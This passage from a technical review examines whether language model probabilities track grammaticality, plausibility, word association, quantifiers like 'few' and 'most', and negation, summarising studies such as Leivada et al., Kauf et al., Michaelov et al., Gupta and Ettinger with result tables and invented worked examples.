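No cutoff in raw probability could perfectly separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Grammatical sentences can be of any length, and adding words eventually makes them less probable than any given ungrammatical sentence. This also helps explain how a model can write almost entirely grammatical text and still separate the two groups badly. To write, it only has to choose among probable continuations. It doesn't have to rank even the strangest grammatical sentence above the most ordinary mistake, as perfect separation would require.

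### Correcting for length and word frequency

Two of the five scoring methods worked best. One was the average log probability per token. The other was the correction for length and word frequency that Popa and colleagues used for Romanian, known as the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR = (log P(s) − sum of log P(w)) / N

Here P(w) is a token's overall frequency and N is the number of tokens. Hu and colleagues show that SLOR measures how much more probable the context makes each token, on average. In the earlier invented example, "dark" had a surprisal of 5 bits after "The room was". If its overall frequency corresponds to a surprisal of 13 bits, the context has reduced its surprisal by 8 bits. SLOR is the average of these reductions over the sentence.

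Hu and colleagues argue that correcting for length and word frequency helps because improbable grammatical sentences tend to be longer and contain rarer words. These corrections make the scores of different messages more alike, but they can't make them equal, because a message can be rare even when every word in it is common.

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" show this clearly. They contain the same words, so the frequency term is the same for both, and so is N. Subtracting one SLOR from the other gives

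SLOR₁ − SLOR₂ = (log P(s₁) − log P(s₂)) / N

The correction only divides the original difference by the number of tokens, so if people write about dogs biting men more often than men biting dogs, the sentence about the dog biting will still score higher.

### The dispute over what probability shows

Hu and others had compared people's judgments of grammar with models' probabilities for minimal pairs. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued that researchers were holding models to a lower standard than people, who can judge a sentence without seeing a second version of it. If probability reflects grammar, Leivada and colleagues reasoned, some cutoff should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

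The next year, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested whether ungrammatical sentences have a distinctive surprisal. They took ordinary sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending in four ways:

| New ending | What is different |
|---|---|
| cold beer | A less frequent phrase, but perfectly normal |
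| water cold | Ungrammatical word order |
| cold tears | Odd, though tears are drinkable |
| cold laptops | Makes no sense, since nobody can drink a laptop |

The original study used four models. A later revision covers eight, with 50 sentences of each kind. Leivada and colleagues expected the ungrammatical endings to raise surprisal most if surprisal reflects grammar.

All three kinds of faulty or odd ending raised surprisal more than the less frequent phrases did. But in seven of the eight models, ungrammatical endings did not differ significantly in surprisal from endings such as "cold tears", and in the eighth, endings such as "cold tears" had higher surprisal. Endings such as "cold laptops" had higher surprisal than ungrammatical ones in every model, with average differences of 2.3 to 4.7 bits.

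Leivada and colleagues compare using surprisal to measure grammar with using a diner's look of disgust to detect too much salt. If only the amount of salt varies between dishes, the look of disgust will correlate with the salt. But too much oregano could produce the same look, so the look alone doesn't show what is wrong with the dish.

The framework of Hu and colleagues predicts results like these. "A glass of water cold" contains an error but is close to a very common message, while "A glass of cold laptops" is grammatical but expresses something people almost never want to say. If the rarity of the message reduces probability more than the error does, the grammatical one will have the higher surprisal. Hu and colleagues also argue that models and people need not take the same test, because a test should suit its subject.

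In the revision, Leivada and colleagues reply that surprisal tracks grammar in minimal pairs only because researchers hold everything else constant. This is true, but controlled experiments work this way. Both sides accept that probability alone can't show whether a sentence is grammatical, but they disagree about what a model has learned when it ranks a pair correctly. Leivada and colleagues suggest that models may give low probabilities to patterns that were rare in their training data, without having learned a rule.

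Their experiment can't distinguish a learned rule from unfamiliarity, because both would raise the surprisal of "water cold". It also tests only one kind of grammatical error. As Leivada and colleagues acknowledge, adjectives normally follow nouns in languages such as Spanish, and the models may have learned that order from text in those languages.

The objection is stronger for tests of meaning, where the researcher has to change the message between the two sentences. The usual minimal pair then can't rule out that one sentence ranks higher because its message is more probable.

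### Looking for grammar inside the models

The linguist Roni Katzir wrote in 2023 that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models. Two studies from 2026 tested this claim by examining hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text and uses to calculate its probabilities. Both used probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a property from the hidden states.

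In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and books and made faulty copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained probes on six base models to tell the originals from the copies, then tested the probes on existing collections such as BLiMP. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe separated BLiMP's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for the average log probability per token. It also ranked 88% of the pairs correctly, compared with 75%.

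The probes did worse than probability on pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", as expected if the probes mainly detect grammar. Across the six models and three English collections, the correlation between the probes' scores and log probability ranged from 0.09 to 0.47, where 1 would mean that both ranked the sentences identically.

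Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested more directly whether a probe might just be detecting probability. They trained some probes on grammatical sentences with low probabilities and ungrammatical sentences with high ones. A probe that relied on probability would learn to treat low-probability sentences as grammatical and do badly on new sentences. But the average accuracy of these probes was at most 3.19 percentage points below that of ordinary probes in each of the 25 models. Testing the probes on implausible sentences lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point on average.

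The evidence is weaker for small models. A probe trained on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook worked on 94% of BLiMP's 67 sets in the largest model, Qwen3-14B, but on only 13% in the smallest, Pythia-14M. The probes also detect properties other than grammar. When Li and Kim tested grammar probes on other properties, such as plausibility and truth, 11% of the tests succeeded, compared with 56% of tests on grammar.

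These results count against Katzir's claim, at least for larger models, because those models' hidden states contain information about grammar that probability alone doesn't explain. The results don't show that the models use this information to predict the next word. Li and Kim also say it remains unknown how a model comes to represent a sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical.

The studies also don't show whether hidden states distinguish what a text entails from what people are likely to say next. Researchers could test this with a similar experiment, training a probe to separate entailed sentences with low probabilities from non-entailed sentences with high ones, then trying it on new examples.

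## How much of the ranking do plausibility, association and frequency explain?

When two sentences express different messages, the more common message tends to get the higher probability. But a word that makes a sentence plausible is often also related to the words around it, and it may be common in general, so any of the three could explain why it ranks first. To separate these influences, researchers write sentences in which plausibility, relatedness and frequency favor different words.

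### Impossible and unlikely events

In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested whether models rank plausible events above implausible ones. The final 2023 version covers five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023). In two of the three sets of sentences, the researchers made the implausible version by swapping two nouns, so both versions contain the same words. Word frequency and length therefore can't explain the ranking, and relatedness between the words can explain little of it.

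| Plausible | Implausible | Pairs | Accuracy of the five models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop. | The laptop bought the teacher. | 128 | 93–98% | 100% |
| The nanny tutored the boy. | The boy tutored the nanny. | 129 | 74–84% | 95% |
| The cop is arresting the criminal. | The criminal is arresting the cop. | 38 | 79–89% | 100% |
| The actor won the award. | The actor won the battle. | 395 | 86–93% | 99% |

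The models did best on the first set, where most of the implausible events are impossible. In the other sets, the implausible events are only unlikely. Humans scored perfectly on the first set partly because Kauf and colleagues excluded participants whose ratings barely separated its possible and impossible sentences.

A model may not need much information about teachers or laptops to get the first set right. "Bought" normally requires a living buyer, a requirement linguists call a selectional restriction. Text contains many sentences with a noun for a person before "bought" and a noun for an object after it. Kauf and colleagues also tried a much simpler method that only measures how strongly each verb is associated with its subject and object. It ranked 66% of the teacher-and-laptop pairs correctly, and a more elaborate system built on word associations reached 90%.

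Both of these simpler systems were at chance on the nanny pairs, where either person could do the tutoring. The language models scored 74–84% on them, which suggests that they had learned something about who usually tutors whom. One reason unlikely events are harder, according to Kauf and colleagues, is that people tend to write about what is unusual, as in the kidney example. Unlikely events are therefore overrepresented in text, while impossible ones hardly appear.

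Plausibility mattered much less when Kauf and colleagues looked at the scores of individual sentences instead of pairs. The models' scores for sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" correlated with their scores for the swapped versions, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", at between 0.57 and 0.95. People's ratings showed no such positive correlation. Word choice also affected the models' scores when the event stayed almost the same. For sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", the correlation was 0.90 in people's ratings but between 0.27 and 0.56 in the models' scores.

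### When the impossible word is the related one

In the teacher-and-laptop pairs, the possible event is also an ordinary one. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether models still rank possible events above impossible ones when the possible event is unusual. They took sentences from an earlier experiment with human readers, each with five endings. One begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the":

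| Ending | Possible | Plausible | Related to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

Each pair has one possible ending and one impossible ending. The paper describes 35 base models and 154 English pairs for each comparison, although its appendix lists scores for 40 models. The next table covers all 40.

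| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 99% | 95.5% and 100% |
| doctor | medication | 93% | 85.8% and 98.1% |
| patient | stamp | 95% | 87.1% and 98.7% |
| patient | medication | 75% | 69.0% and 79.4% |
| guest | stamp | 78% | 68.4% and 84.5% |
| guest | medication | 32% | 16.8% and 42.6% |

The models were nearly always right with endings like "doctor". Every model did worse than chance when the possible word was unrelated and the impossible one was related. Most of the models gave sentences like "discovered by the medication" a higher probability than sentences like "discovered by the guest" in about two-thirds of these pairs.

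Relatedness can't be the only influence, though. It is roughly equal for "patient" and "medication", and for "guest" and "stamp", yet the models ranked 75% and 78% of such pairs correctly. The possible word's advantage could come from knowledge that medication can't discover anything, or just from a tendency to put nouns for people after "discovered by the". When "guest" is compared with "medication", relatedness usually outweighs this advantage.

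Michaelov and colleagues chose these sentences so that relatedness would favor the wrong answer. In most writing, the related word is also the sensible one, so the 32% doesn't estimate how often models go wrong in ordinary text.

They found a similar pattern in Mandarin, with 57 pairs per comparison and 25 models trained on the language. These sentences differ in the verb. A student can solve a math problem or, less usually, hang it up, but can't baffle or restrain it. When "hung" was compared with the related verb "baffled", accuracy ranged from 22% to 50%. When it was compared with the unrelated verb "restrained", accuracy was still only 47% to 69%, so many models barely separated possible from impossible even without a misleading related word. It is also less certain that the Mandarin sentences are clear-cut, because the researchers who wrote them, unlike the English team, didn't report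 checking their plausibility with raters.

### Relatedness, plausibility and frequency

Michaelov and colleagues then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. They used the relatedness, plausibility and frequency of both the possible and the impossible word to predict whether a model would rank an English pair correctly. The relatedness figures came from an older method based on which words occur in similar documents. The plausibility figures, which the researchers call typicality, came from people's ratings.

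All six factors mattered. Models were more often right when the possible word was more related, plausible or frequent, and less often right when the impossible word was. Leaving out the frequency of either word worsened the predictions more than leaving out its relatedness or plausibility. Models may therefore have given some of the impossible words a higher probability partly because those words were more common, and Michaelov and colleagues say future work should examine this.

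The regression shows that the three influences are at least partly separate, but not how much of the rankings each one explains. It can't measure the effect of possibility, because every pair contains one possible and one impossible word. It also doesn't include the number of tokens in each word. Rare words are more likely to be split into several tokens, so part of the apparent effect of frequency could come from this splitting.

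Larger models and longer training did not remove the problem. Michaelov and colleagues tested ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at twenty points in training. By the end, accuracy on pairs like "doctor" and "medication" was 61% for the smallest model and 92% for the largest. On pairs like "guest" and "medication", it was 30% for the smallest and 29% for the largest, which had scored 46% before training.

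Newer models were not always better either. The two original Gemma models scored 40% and 41% on these pairs, while their Gemma 2 successors scored 18% and 17%. Developers train these models to predict text, and relatedness usually helps with that, so a better predictor may rely on it more. None of the 40 models has more than 14 billion parameters, so the strongest models of 2026 could behave differently.

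All of the impossible English sentences are animacy violations, in which something lifeless does what only a living thing can do. Other events are impossible even though every word fits its role, as in Kauf and colleagues' example "She gave birth to her mother". Neither study shows how models rank sentences like that one.

The sentences also contain no logical words such as "not" or "few". If a related word can outweigh the fact that medication doesn't discover things, it might also outweigh a logical word. Testing this requires changing the logical word, as the quantifier experiments do.

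A model that ranks sentences wrongly may still have information about possibility. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in models' hidden states. They started with sets of sentences, such as one about chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". For each pair of sentence types, such as probable and impossible, they calculated the average difference between a model's hidden states for the two types. They then used these differences to classify sentences from other studies, including the one that Michaelov and colleagues took their English sentences from.

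In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the method reliably distinguished "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" from "The scientific research was funded by the microscope". Comparing probabilities tended to give the wrong answer on such pairs. Results in smaller models were mixed. Lepori and colleagues also added the differences to the hidden states of two models while they generated text. The continuations became stranger, roughly as intended. This is preliminary evidence that the information can affect what a model writes, even if relatedness outweighs it in some rankings.

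### Synonyms and spellings

A model can rank answers wrongly for reasons that have little to do with the event a sentence describes. One is that the same idea can be worded in many ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't among the options. This leaves less for "whirlpool bath", which may end up below "puddle".

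Spelling can have the same effect. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When Holtzman and colleagues replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" ranked higher. The country was the same, but people rarely write its name that way.

Holtzman and colleagues removed this competition by reversing cause and effect. In the original version, GPT-3 ranked "it was crowded" above "it was 3 AM" as the continuation of "The bar closed because", although bars usually close because of the hour. In the reversed version, the researchers scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so", and it correctly scored higher after "It was 3 AM so". The reversed version compares the same text after two contexts, as the columns of the lamp table do.

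The reversed version was also less sensitive to small changes in wording. Replacing "3 AM" with "3:30 AM" lowered the log probability of the original answer from about −16 to −20, but in the reversed version the log probability of "the bar closed" stayed at about −12.

Over the whole test, however, reversing the sentences made little difference to accuracy. It rose in four of the eight models, fell in three and stayed the same in one. In the largest GPT-3, it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Reversed sentences can sound less natural, which may have canceled some of the benefit. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition between forms was the main reason ordinary probability scored lower, but it is hard to tell from these figures how large the effect was.

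It is sometimes possible to rule the effect out. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give a simple condition. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. All other answers together have 0.10. Even if every one of them meant "puddle", its total would only rise to 0.45, so the ranking would stay the same. In general, synonyms can't change the ranking if

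1 − (sum of the options' probabilities) < P(first option) − P(second option)

Most comparisons of single words don't meet this condition. In the invented lamp example, "dark" had a probability of 0.12 and "bright" 0.08 after "The lamp was on, so the room was". The difference is 0.04, but other words share the remaining 0.80. If words such as "light", "lit" and "sunny" had a combined probability of 0.10, the model would give a bright room more probability overall, even though it ranked "dark" above "bright".

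Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the options in the prompt, together with an example or two, greatly increased the options' total probability. When models trained to follow instructions were given two examples, synonyms could have affected at most 5% of the answers on each of three tests. But in some models trained only to predict text, accuracy fell substantially once the prompt listed the options, so synonyms were not the only cause of those models' errors.

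### Length and tokens

The usual correction for length is to average over tokens, but this can create a new problem when words split into different numbers of tokens. The next example uses invented numbers and treats "dentist" as one token and "milliner" (a hat maker) as two.

| Word | Surprisal of each token in bits | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| dentist | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| mill + iner | 10 and 1 | 11 | 5.5 |

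The sum correctly ranks "dentist" as more probable, because its surprisal is 8 bits and that of "milliner" is 11. The average ranks "milliner" higher because the second half of the word is easy to predict from the first, which lowers its average surprisal.

Averaging still often helps. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this may be because most tokens in a model's vocabulary are about equally frequent. If so, the number of tokens in an answer roughly measures how rare its wording is, and averaging partly corrects for rarity. They propose a more direct correction, which is to divide the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral context such as "the answer is:". An answer then scores well if the question makes it much more probable than the neutral context does.

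No method was best on every test. The next table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on three of them.

| Test | Sum | Average per token | Compared with a neutral context |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

The model and the questions are the same in each row, so the differences come entirely from the scoring. On HellaSwag, switching from one reasonable scoring method to another changes the result by almost 24 percentage points, which is more than many of the gaps between models that researchers interpret as differences in knowledge.

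Models such as BERT predict a hidden token from the words on both sides. The standard way of scoring them gave words with several tokens scores that were too high, because in a word like "milliner", "mill" is easy to guess when "iner" is visible. Kauf and colleagues avoided this by also hiding the word's remaining tokens. A space can also affect scores, because "Paris" may be a different token with a space before it. Katz puts a space before the candidate answers so that their tokens match those in normal text.

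### When models do not follow plausibility

A small study of Turkish suggests that we also can't assume plausibility explains every correct ranking that the logical words do not, even though language models have learned a good deal about events. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) used sentences such as "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong". In Turkish, as in English, either the bodyguard or the model could have run away. Plausibility favors the model, because a model is more likely to run from reporters than a bodyguard is.

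Karakaş wrote 40 sentences of this kind. In half of them plausibility favored the main noun ("bodyguard" in the example), and in the other half it favored the other noun. Eighty-six Turkish speakers read the sentences and answered a question about who had done the action described. For the language models, Karakaş compared the average log probability per token of two continuations, one for each reading. The table shows how often people and models chose the main noun.

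| | Plausibility favors the main noun | Plausibility favors the other noun | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.2% | 26.3% | +38.9 |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-Turkish | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Qwen3-30B (20 sentences only) | 70% | 90% | −20 |

People's answers shifted a lot toward plausibility. None of the models showed a statistically significant change in its choices. In Qwen3, the difference between the two log probabilities did change significantly, but in the wrong direction.

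Turkish GPT-2 chose the other noun just as often when plausibility favored the main noun as when it favored the other one, so it had a fixed preference that happened to be right in one condition. In that condition, the model chose the other noun 70% of the time, close to the 74% for people. Testing only those sentences would have made it look as if the model had used knowledge of the world.

The study is too small to show that language models in general ignore plausibility in such sentences. It covers three models, two of which had training beyond predicting text, and Karakaş left out the strongest systems for Turkish. People answered a question while the models ranked continuations, so the tasks differed. Turkish words also carry long chains of suffixes, which models may split into many tokens, and this can affect an average per token. Kauf and colleagues show that plausibility does influence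 rankings in simple English sentences. To find out whether it does so in a particular test, researchers have to change which answer is plausible and check whether the ranking changes too.

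## Do models use "few" and "most" when they predict the next word?

"Most postmen carry mail" is true and "Few postmen carry mail" is false, but "mail" is related to "postmen" in both. Comparing the probability a model gives "mail" in each sentence can therefore show whether the quantifier outweighs that relatedness. "Most" means roughly "more than half", while "few" has no fixed limit. *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?* (2024) notes that listeners decide how many counts as "few" partly from what they know about the topic. This vagueness matters little for postmen, because nearly all of them carry mail and hardly any carry oil.

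### Larger models did worse after "few"

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Rarely a problem?*, tested 22 models on 960 English sentences, which came from experiments on readers' brain responses. The sentences use 120 phrases such as "postmen carry", each with four quantifiers and two endings:

| Quantifier | Typical ending | Atypical ending | Ending that counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most postmen carry … | mail | oil | mail |
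| Almost all postmen carry … | mail | oil | mail |
| Few postmen carry … | mail | oil | oil |
| Almost no postmen carry … | mail | oil | oil |

Each model had to rank the right ending above the wrong one. All 22 models did poorly after "few" and similar quantifiers, and the larger models generally did worse than the smaller ones. This pattern, called inverse scaling, is unusual because larger models do better on most tests.

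Michaelov and Bergen suggest that "few" might be hard for models because it is rare, while words like "postmen" and "mail" often occur together. Models are therefore trained on many examples of the association but not many of how "few" affects it. They also suggest that larger models come closer to people's immediate reactions to a sentence than to their considered judgments.

### The same curves without the quantifier

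Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, reanalyzed the log probabilities published by Michaelov and Bergen, which cover five families of models, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion for the largest GPT-3. Gupta compared the probabilities of "mail" and "oil" after "Postmen carry", with no quantifier, and plotted accuracy against model size. The curves looked almost identical to the ones with quantifiers.

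The scores therefore measured how typical the ending was. The invented numbers in the next table show how this produces inverse scaling in models that ignore quantifiers completely.

| Model | Phrases where the typical ending ranks higher | Accuracy after "most" | Accuracy after "few" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Medium | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Large | 90% | 90% | 10% |

The larger models have learned more about what postmen carry. This raises their accuracy after "most" and lowers it by the same amount after "few", although models of every size handle "few" equally well.

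Gupta's result undermines the conclusion that larger models understand "few" less well, but not the observation that models usually still prefer "mail" after "few". If "few" had often reversed the ranking, removing it would have changed the curves.

Gupta also objects that none of the typical endings was among the 100 most probable next words in GPT-2 Large. This matters less, because a model can rank two words correctly even if it gives both a low probability. A better objection is that "oil" is only one of many atypical endings. GPT-2 Large gives "fish" an even lower probability than "oil", so whether a model gets a phrase right may depend on which atypical word the researchers picked.

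### Keeping the word and changing the quantifier

Gupta instead compares the probability of the same word after two quantifiers. "Mail" should be more probable after "most" than after "few", and the reverse should hold for "oil". As in the columns of the lamp example, this comparison cancels out whatever makes a word probable regardless of the quantifier, such as the association between "mail" and postmen.

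The following probabilities are invented, and show how the two methods can disagree about the same model.

| Context | "mail" | "oil" |
|---|---|---|
| Most postmen carry … | 0.32 | 0.0025 |
| Few postmen carry … | 0.08 | 0.005 |

Michaelov and Bergen compare the two words within each row. "Mail" is 128 times as probable as "oil" after "most", which counts as right, and 16 times as probable after "few", which counts as wrong. Gupta compares the two probabilities in each column. "Mail" becomes less probable when "few" replaces "most", and "oil" becomes more probable, so both comparisons count as right.

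In base-2 logarithms, "few" reduces the preference for "mail" from 7 bits to 4. This 3-bit shift toward "oil" is in the right direction, but reversing the ranking would take a shift of more than 7 bits. A stronger original association requires a larger shift, so a larger model could respond more strongly to "few" than a smaller one and still rank more of the phrases wrongly.

On the real data, accuracy by Gupta's method rose with model size, the opposite of the trend that Michaelov and Bergen reported after "few". But even the largest GPT-3 reached only about 61%, and random guessing would score 50%. If a model used the quantifier correctly in some comparisons and guessed in the rest, it would score 61% by using the quantifier in 22% of them and guessing right in half of the remaining 78%.

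### Adding a quantifier to a bare sentence

The comparison between "most" and "few" can't show which of the two words a model responds to. Gupta therefore ran a second experiment, which compared each quantifier with no quantifier:

| Change | "mail" should become | "oil" should become | Accuracy as models got larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Postmen carry" to "Few postmen carry" | Less probable | More probable | Rose |
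| "Postmen carry" to "Most postmen carry" | More probable | Less probable | Fell |

Inverse scaling now appeared with "most" instead of "few". Gupta concludes that larger models are worse at understanding "most".

That conclusion depends on what "Postmen carry mail" means without a quantifier. Linguists call such a sentence a generic, a generalization that doesn't specify how many and allows exceptions. "Birds fly", for example, is true even though penguins don't. Collacciani, Rambelli and Bolognesi (2024), in *Quantifying Generalizations*, argue that a generic like "Clocks are round" is equivalent to "Most clocks are round", and they expect a model to score the two as about equally surprising. If "Postmen carry mail" already means something close to "Most postmen carry mail", adding "most" should do little to raise the probability a model gives "mail".

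"Most" might even lower the probability of a typical word. A writer who begins "Most postmen carry" may be about to name something that some postmen do without, such as a spare pair of socks. In the invented example, suppose that "mail" has a probability of 0.40 after "Postmen carry", 0.32 after "Most postmen carry", and 0.08 after "Few postmen carry". On this word, the model would fail Gupta's test of "most" but pass the test of "few" and the direct comparison between the two. Its probabilities could still accurately reflect what people write.

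Later evidence supports this reading of generics. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues used three Mistral models to find which of "all", "most" and "some" best fitted generics from real text (*Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, 2024). "All" and "most" each fitted best about 40% of the time, and "some" about 18%. So the falling accuracy with "most" may show that larger models have learned how people use generics. Gupta's data can't confirm this or rule it out, because they don't separately measure how the models interpret the bare sentences.

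### Would anyone write "Few postmen carry oil"?

Michaelov and Bergen count "oil" as the right ending for "Few postmen carry". The resulting sentence is true, but hardly anyone would have a reason to write it. People often use "few" to correct an expectation, as in "Few postmen carry cash", and nobody expects postmen to carry oil. A model that predicts text well should therefore assign the sentence a low probability.

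"Mail" is also a reasonable next word after "Few postmen carry" because the sentence can continue. "Few postmen carry mail on Sundays" and "Few postmen carry mail on horseback these days" are both sensible, and the probability of "mail" includes all such continuations. A model could therefore use "few" exactly as people do and still rank "mail" above "oil". People's plausibility ratings of complete sentences measure something different, since raters know where the sentence ends and don't have to consider whether anyone would write it.

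Gupta's method reduces this problem, because "oil" only has to be more probable after "few" than after "most". But it isn't obvious whether people would write "Few postmen carry oil", which is pointless, more often than "Most postmen carry oil", which is false. The comparison for "mail" is clearer, since people have more reason to write that most postmen carry it than that few do. Gupta's 61% is an average over typical endings like "mail" and atypical ones like "oil", so it could result from 72% on the typical endings and 50%, the chance level, on the atypical ones.

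Newer models also give low probabilities to some statements that are true but uninformative. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tested models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3 and Qwen3 families on pairs in which a narrow statement implies a broader one, such as "Rex is a poodle" and "Rex is a dog". On average, larger models gave the broader statements lower probabilities. In Gemma-3 and Qwen3, they also gave the narrower ones higher probabilities. In every family, the smallest model was the most logically consistent, and the largest was the least consistent or close to it.

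This is inverse scaling again, in models released years after GPT-3. Larger models may be worse at implication, or they may be better at predicting what people write, because someone who knows that Rex is a poodle will often say so. The probabilities alone fit both explanations, as Gupta's results for "most" did.

### Scoring the whole sentence or only its end

Collacciani and colleagues also reject Gupta's more favorable result. They put "no", "few", "some", "most" and "all" in front of 1,837 generics, including the sentences about postmen. Either people had chosen the quantifier that suited each generic, or the researchers had inferred it. A model was right if the version with that quantifier had the lowest average surprisal per token. For example, "Few smugglers transport umbrellas" should have a lower surprisal than "Most smugglers transport umbrellas".

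The six models, none with more than about 7 billion parameters, mostly failed. Sentences with "some", "most" and "all" tended to have lower surprisal regardless of the rest of the sentence, although this was less clear in Llama-2. Collacciani and colleagues suggest that a general preference for "most" over "few" also explains Gupta's scores. A model with such a preference would be right about "mail" and wrong about "oil", and so would score 50%.

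There are two reasons to doubt that this explains everything. A general preference gives exactly 50%, so it can account for the weaker scores but not for a rise to 61%. The two studies also scored different things. Gupta scored only the last word, given everything before it, so the rarity of "few" as an opening word didn't count. The other study scored whole sentences, and by the chain rule, the probability of a sentence includes the probability of its first word. If "Most" begins one sentence in 256 and "Few" one in 4,096, the sentence with "few" gets 4 extra bits of surprisal from its first word alone.

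Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues showed how much this choice matters. They collected 2,873 sentences from web pages and Reddit that people had written with "all", "most", "some" or no quantifier. For each sentence, they tried all four versions and scored only the words after the verb. With "Tigers have stripes", this means comparing the surprisal of "stripes" in four contexts:

- All tigers have …
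- Most tigers have …
- Some tigers have …
- Tigers have …

The version with the lowest surprisal wins. In Mistral-7B, the version that people had originally written won most often in each group. When "some" lost, it usually lost to "most" and rarely to "all", as one would expect from their meanings. A general preference for one quantifier can't explain this, because different quantifiers won in different groups. When the researchers scored whole sentences instead, the sensitivity to quantifiers disappeared, as it had for Collacciani and colleagues.

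Another advantage of these sentences over the ones about postmen is that somebody thought each was worth writing. However, a model could also do well by learning which phrases tend to follow "some" or "most". Some of the web pages may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers added Reddit comments from 2024. They left testing "few" for future work.

### Asking the models instead

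Other researchers have used prompting, with mixed results. Collacciani and colleagues took versions of Llama-2 and Mistral trained to follow instructions and asked them which of the five quantified sentences was the most truthful. For the sentences that called for "few", Llama-2 was right 9% of the time and Mistral never was. Both usually chose "some". This mistake is less serious than it looks from the scores, because "Some clocks are round" is true even if people would rather say "most".

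If the prompt describes a scene, the answer doesn't depend on what the model knows about clocks or postmen. In *GQG*, Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023) told models, for example, that 49 of 50 apples are large and one is small, then asked whether less than half of the apples are large. Five Pythia models scored between 46% and 52% on 18,360 such questions, and accuracy did not clearly improve with model size. Always answering "false" would have scored 53%. The models may have failed partly because they were base models, which had no training in answering questions.

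*Q-COMP* (Sun and Venant, 2026) ran a similar test in French with more capable models. Each scene had six shapes with connections between them, and the models had to find, for instance, every triangle connected to all the squares. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, found the right shapes 98% of the time when the description had one quantifier. Its accuracy fell to 71% with two quantifiers, one inside the other, and to 30% with four.

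Many of GPT-4o's errors involved descriptions that are logically true but nobody would use. One was for diamonds connected to no square that is connected to at least two diamonds, in a scene without any squares. Every diamond fits because there are no squares, but GPT-4o answered that none did. It was wrong in 36 of 58 cases of this kind. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, often treated "all the triangles" as requiring at least two triangles. People might read the phrase the same way in conversation, so these errors resemble the problem with "oil", where a model's predictions about normal speech conflict with the strict logical meaning.

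*Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that models also differ significantly from people in how they use "a few", "some", "many" and "most" to describe different proportions of squares in images. But "a few" differs in meaning from "few". "A few postmen carry oil" draws attention to the postmen who do, while "Few postmen carry oil" draws attention to how rare they are.

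None of these later studies scores the same word after "few" and after "most", as Gupta did. The 61% therefore applies only to GPT-3, a 2020 model, and the strongest models of 2026 could do much better on the same comparison.

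## Can a model respond to "not" and still prefer the wrong word?

"Not" should be a simpler test than "few", which has a vague limit. If "A robin is a bird" is true, "A robin is not a bird" is false. But a model can give "bird" a lower probability after "not" and still rank it above a word that would make the sentence true. A study that compares only rankings will miss this change.

### Early results with BERT

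*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested whether two sizes of BERT could predict the last word of simple sentences about categories. For example, "bird" makes a true sentence after "A robin is a" and "tree" makes a false one, but adding "not" reverses this. Both sizes ranked the true word higher in 100% of the affirmative sentences and 0% of the negated ones, so they ranked "bird" above "tree" with or without "not".

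The test has the same weakness as "Few postmen carry oil". "A robin is not a tree" is true, but hardly anyone would write it. Ettinger therefore added a small set of sentences from an earlier study of how people process negation. Some were sentences people might actually use, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very", where "easy" should rank above "difficult". On these natural negated sentences, the smaller BERT was right 87.5% of the time and the larger one 100%. On the less natural negated sentences, both scored 0% again. Ettinger suggests that BERT had probably seen more sentences like the natural ones during training.

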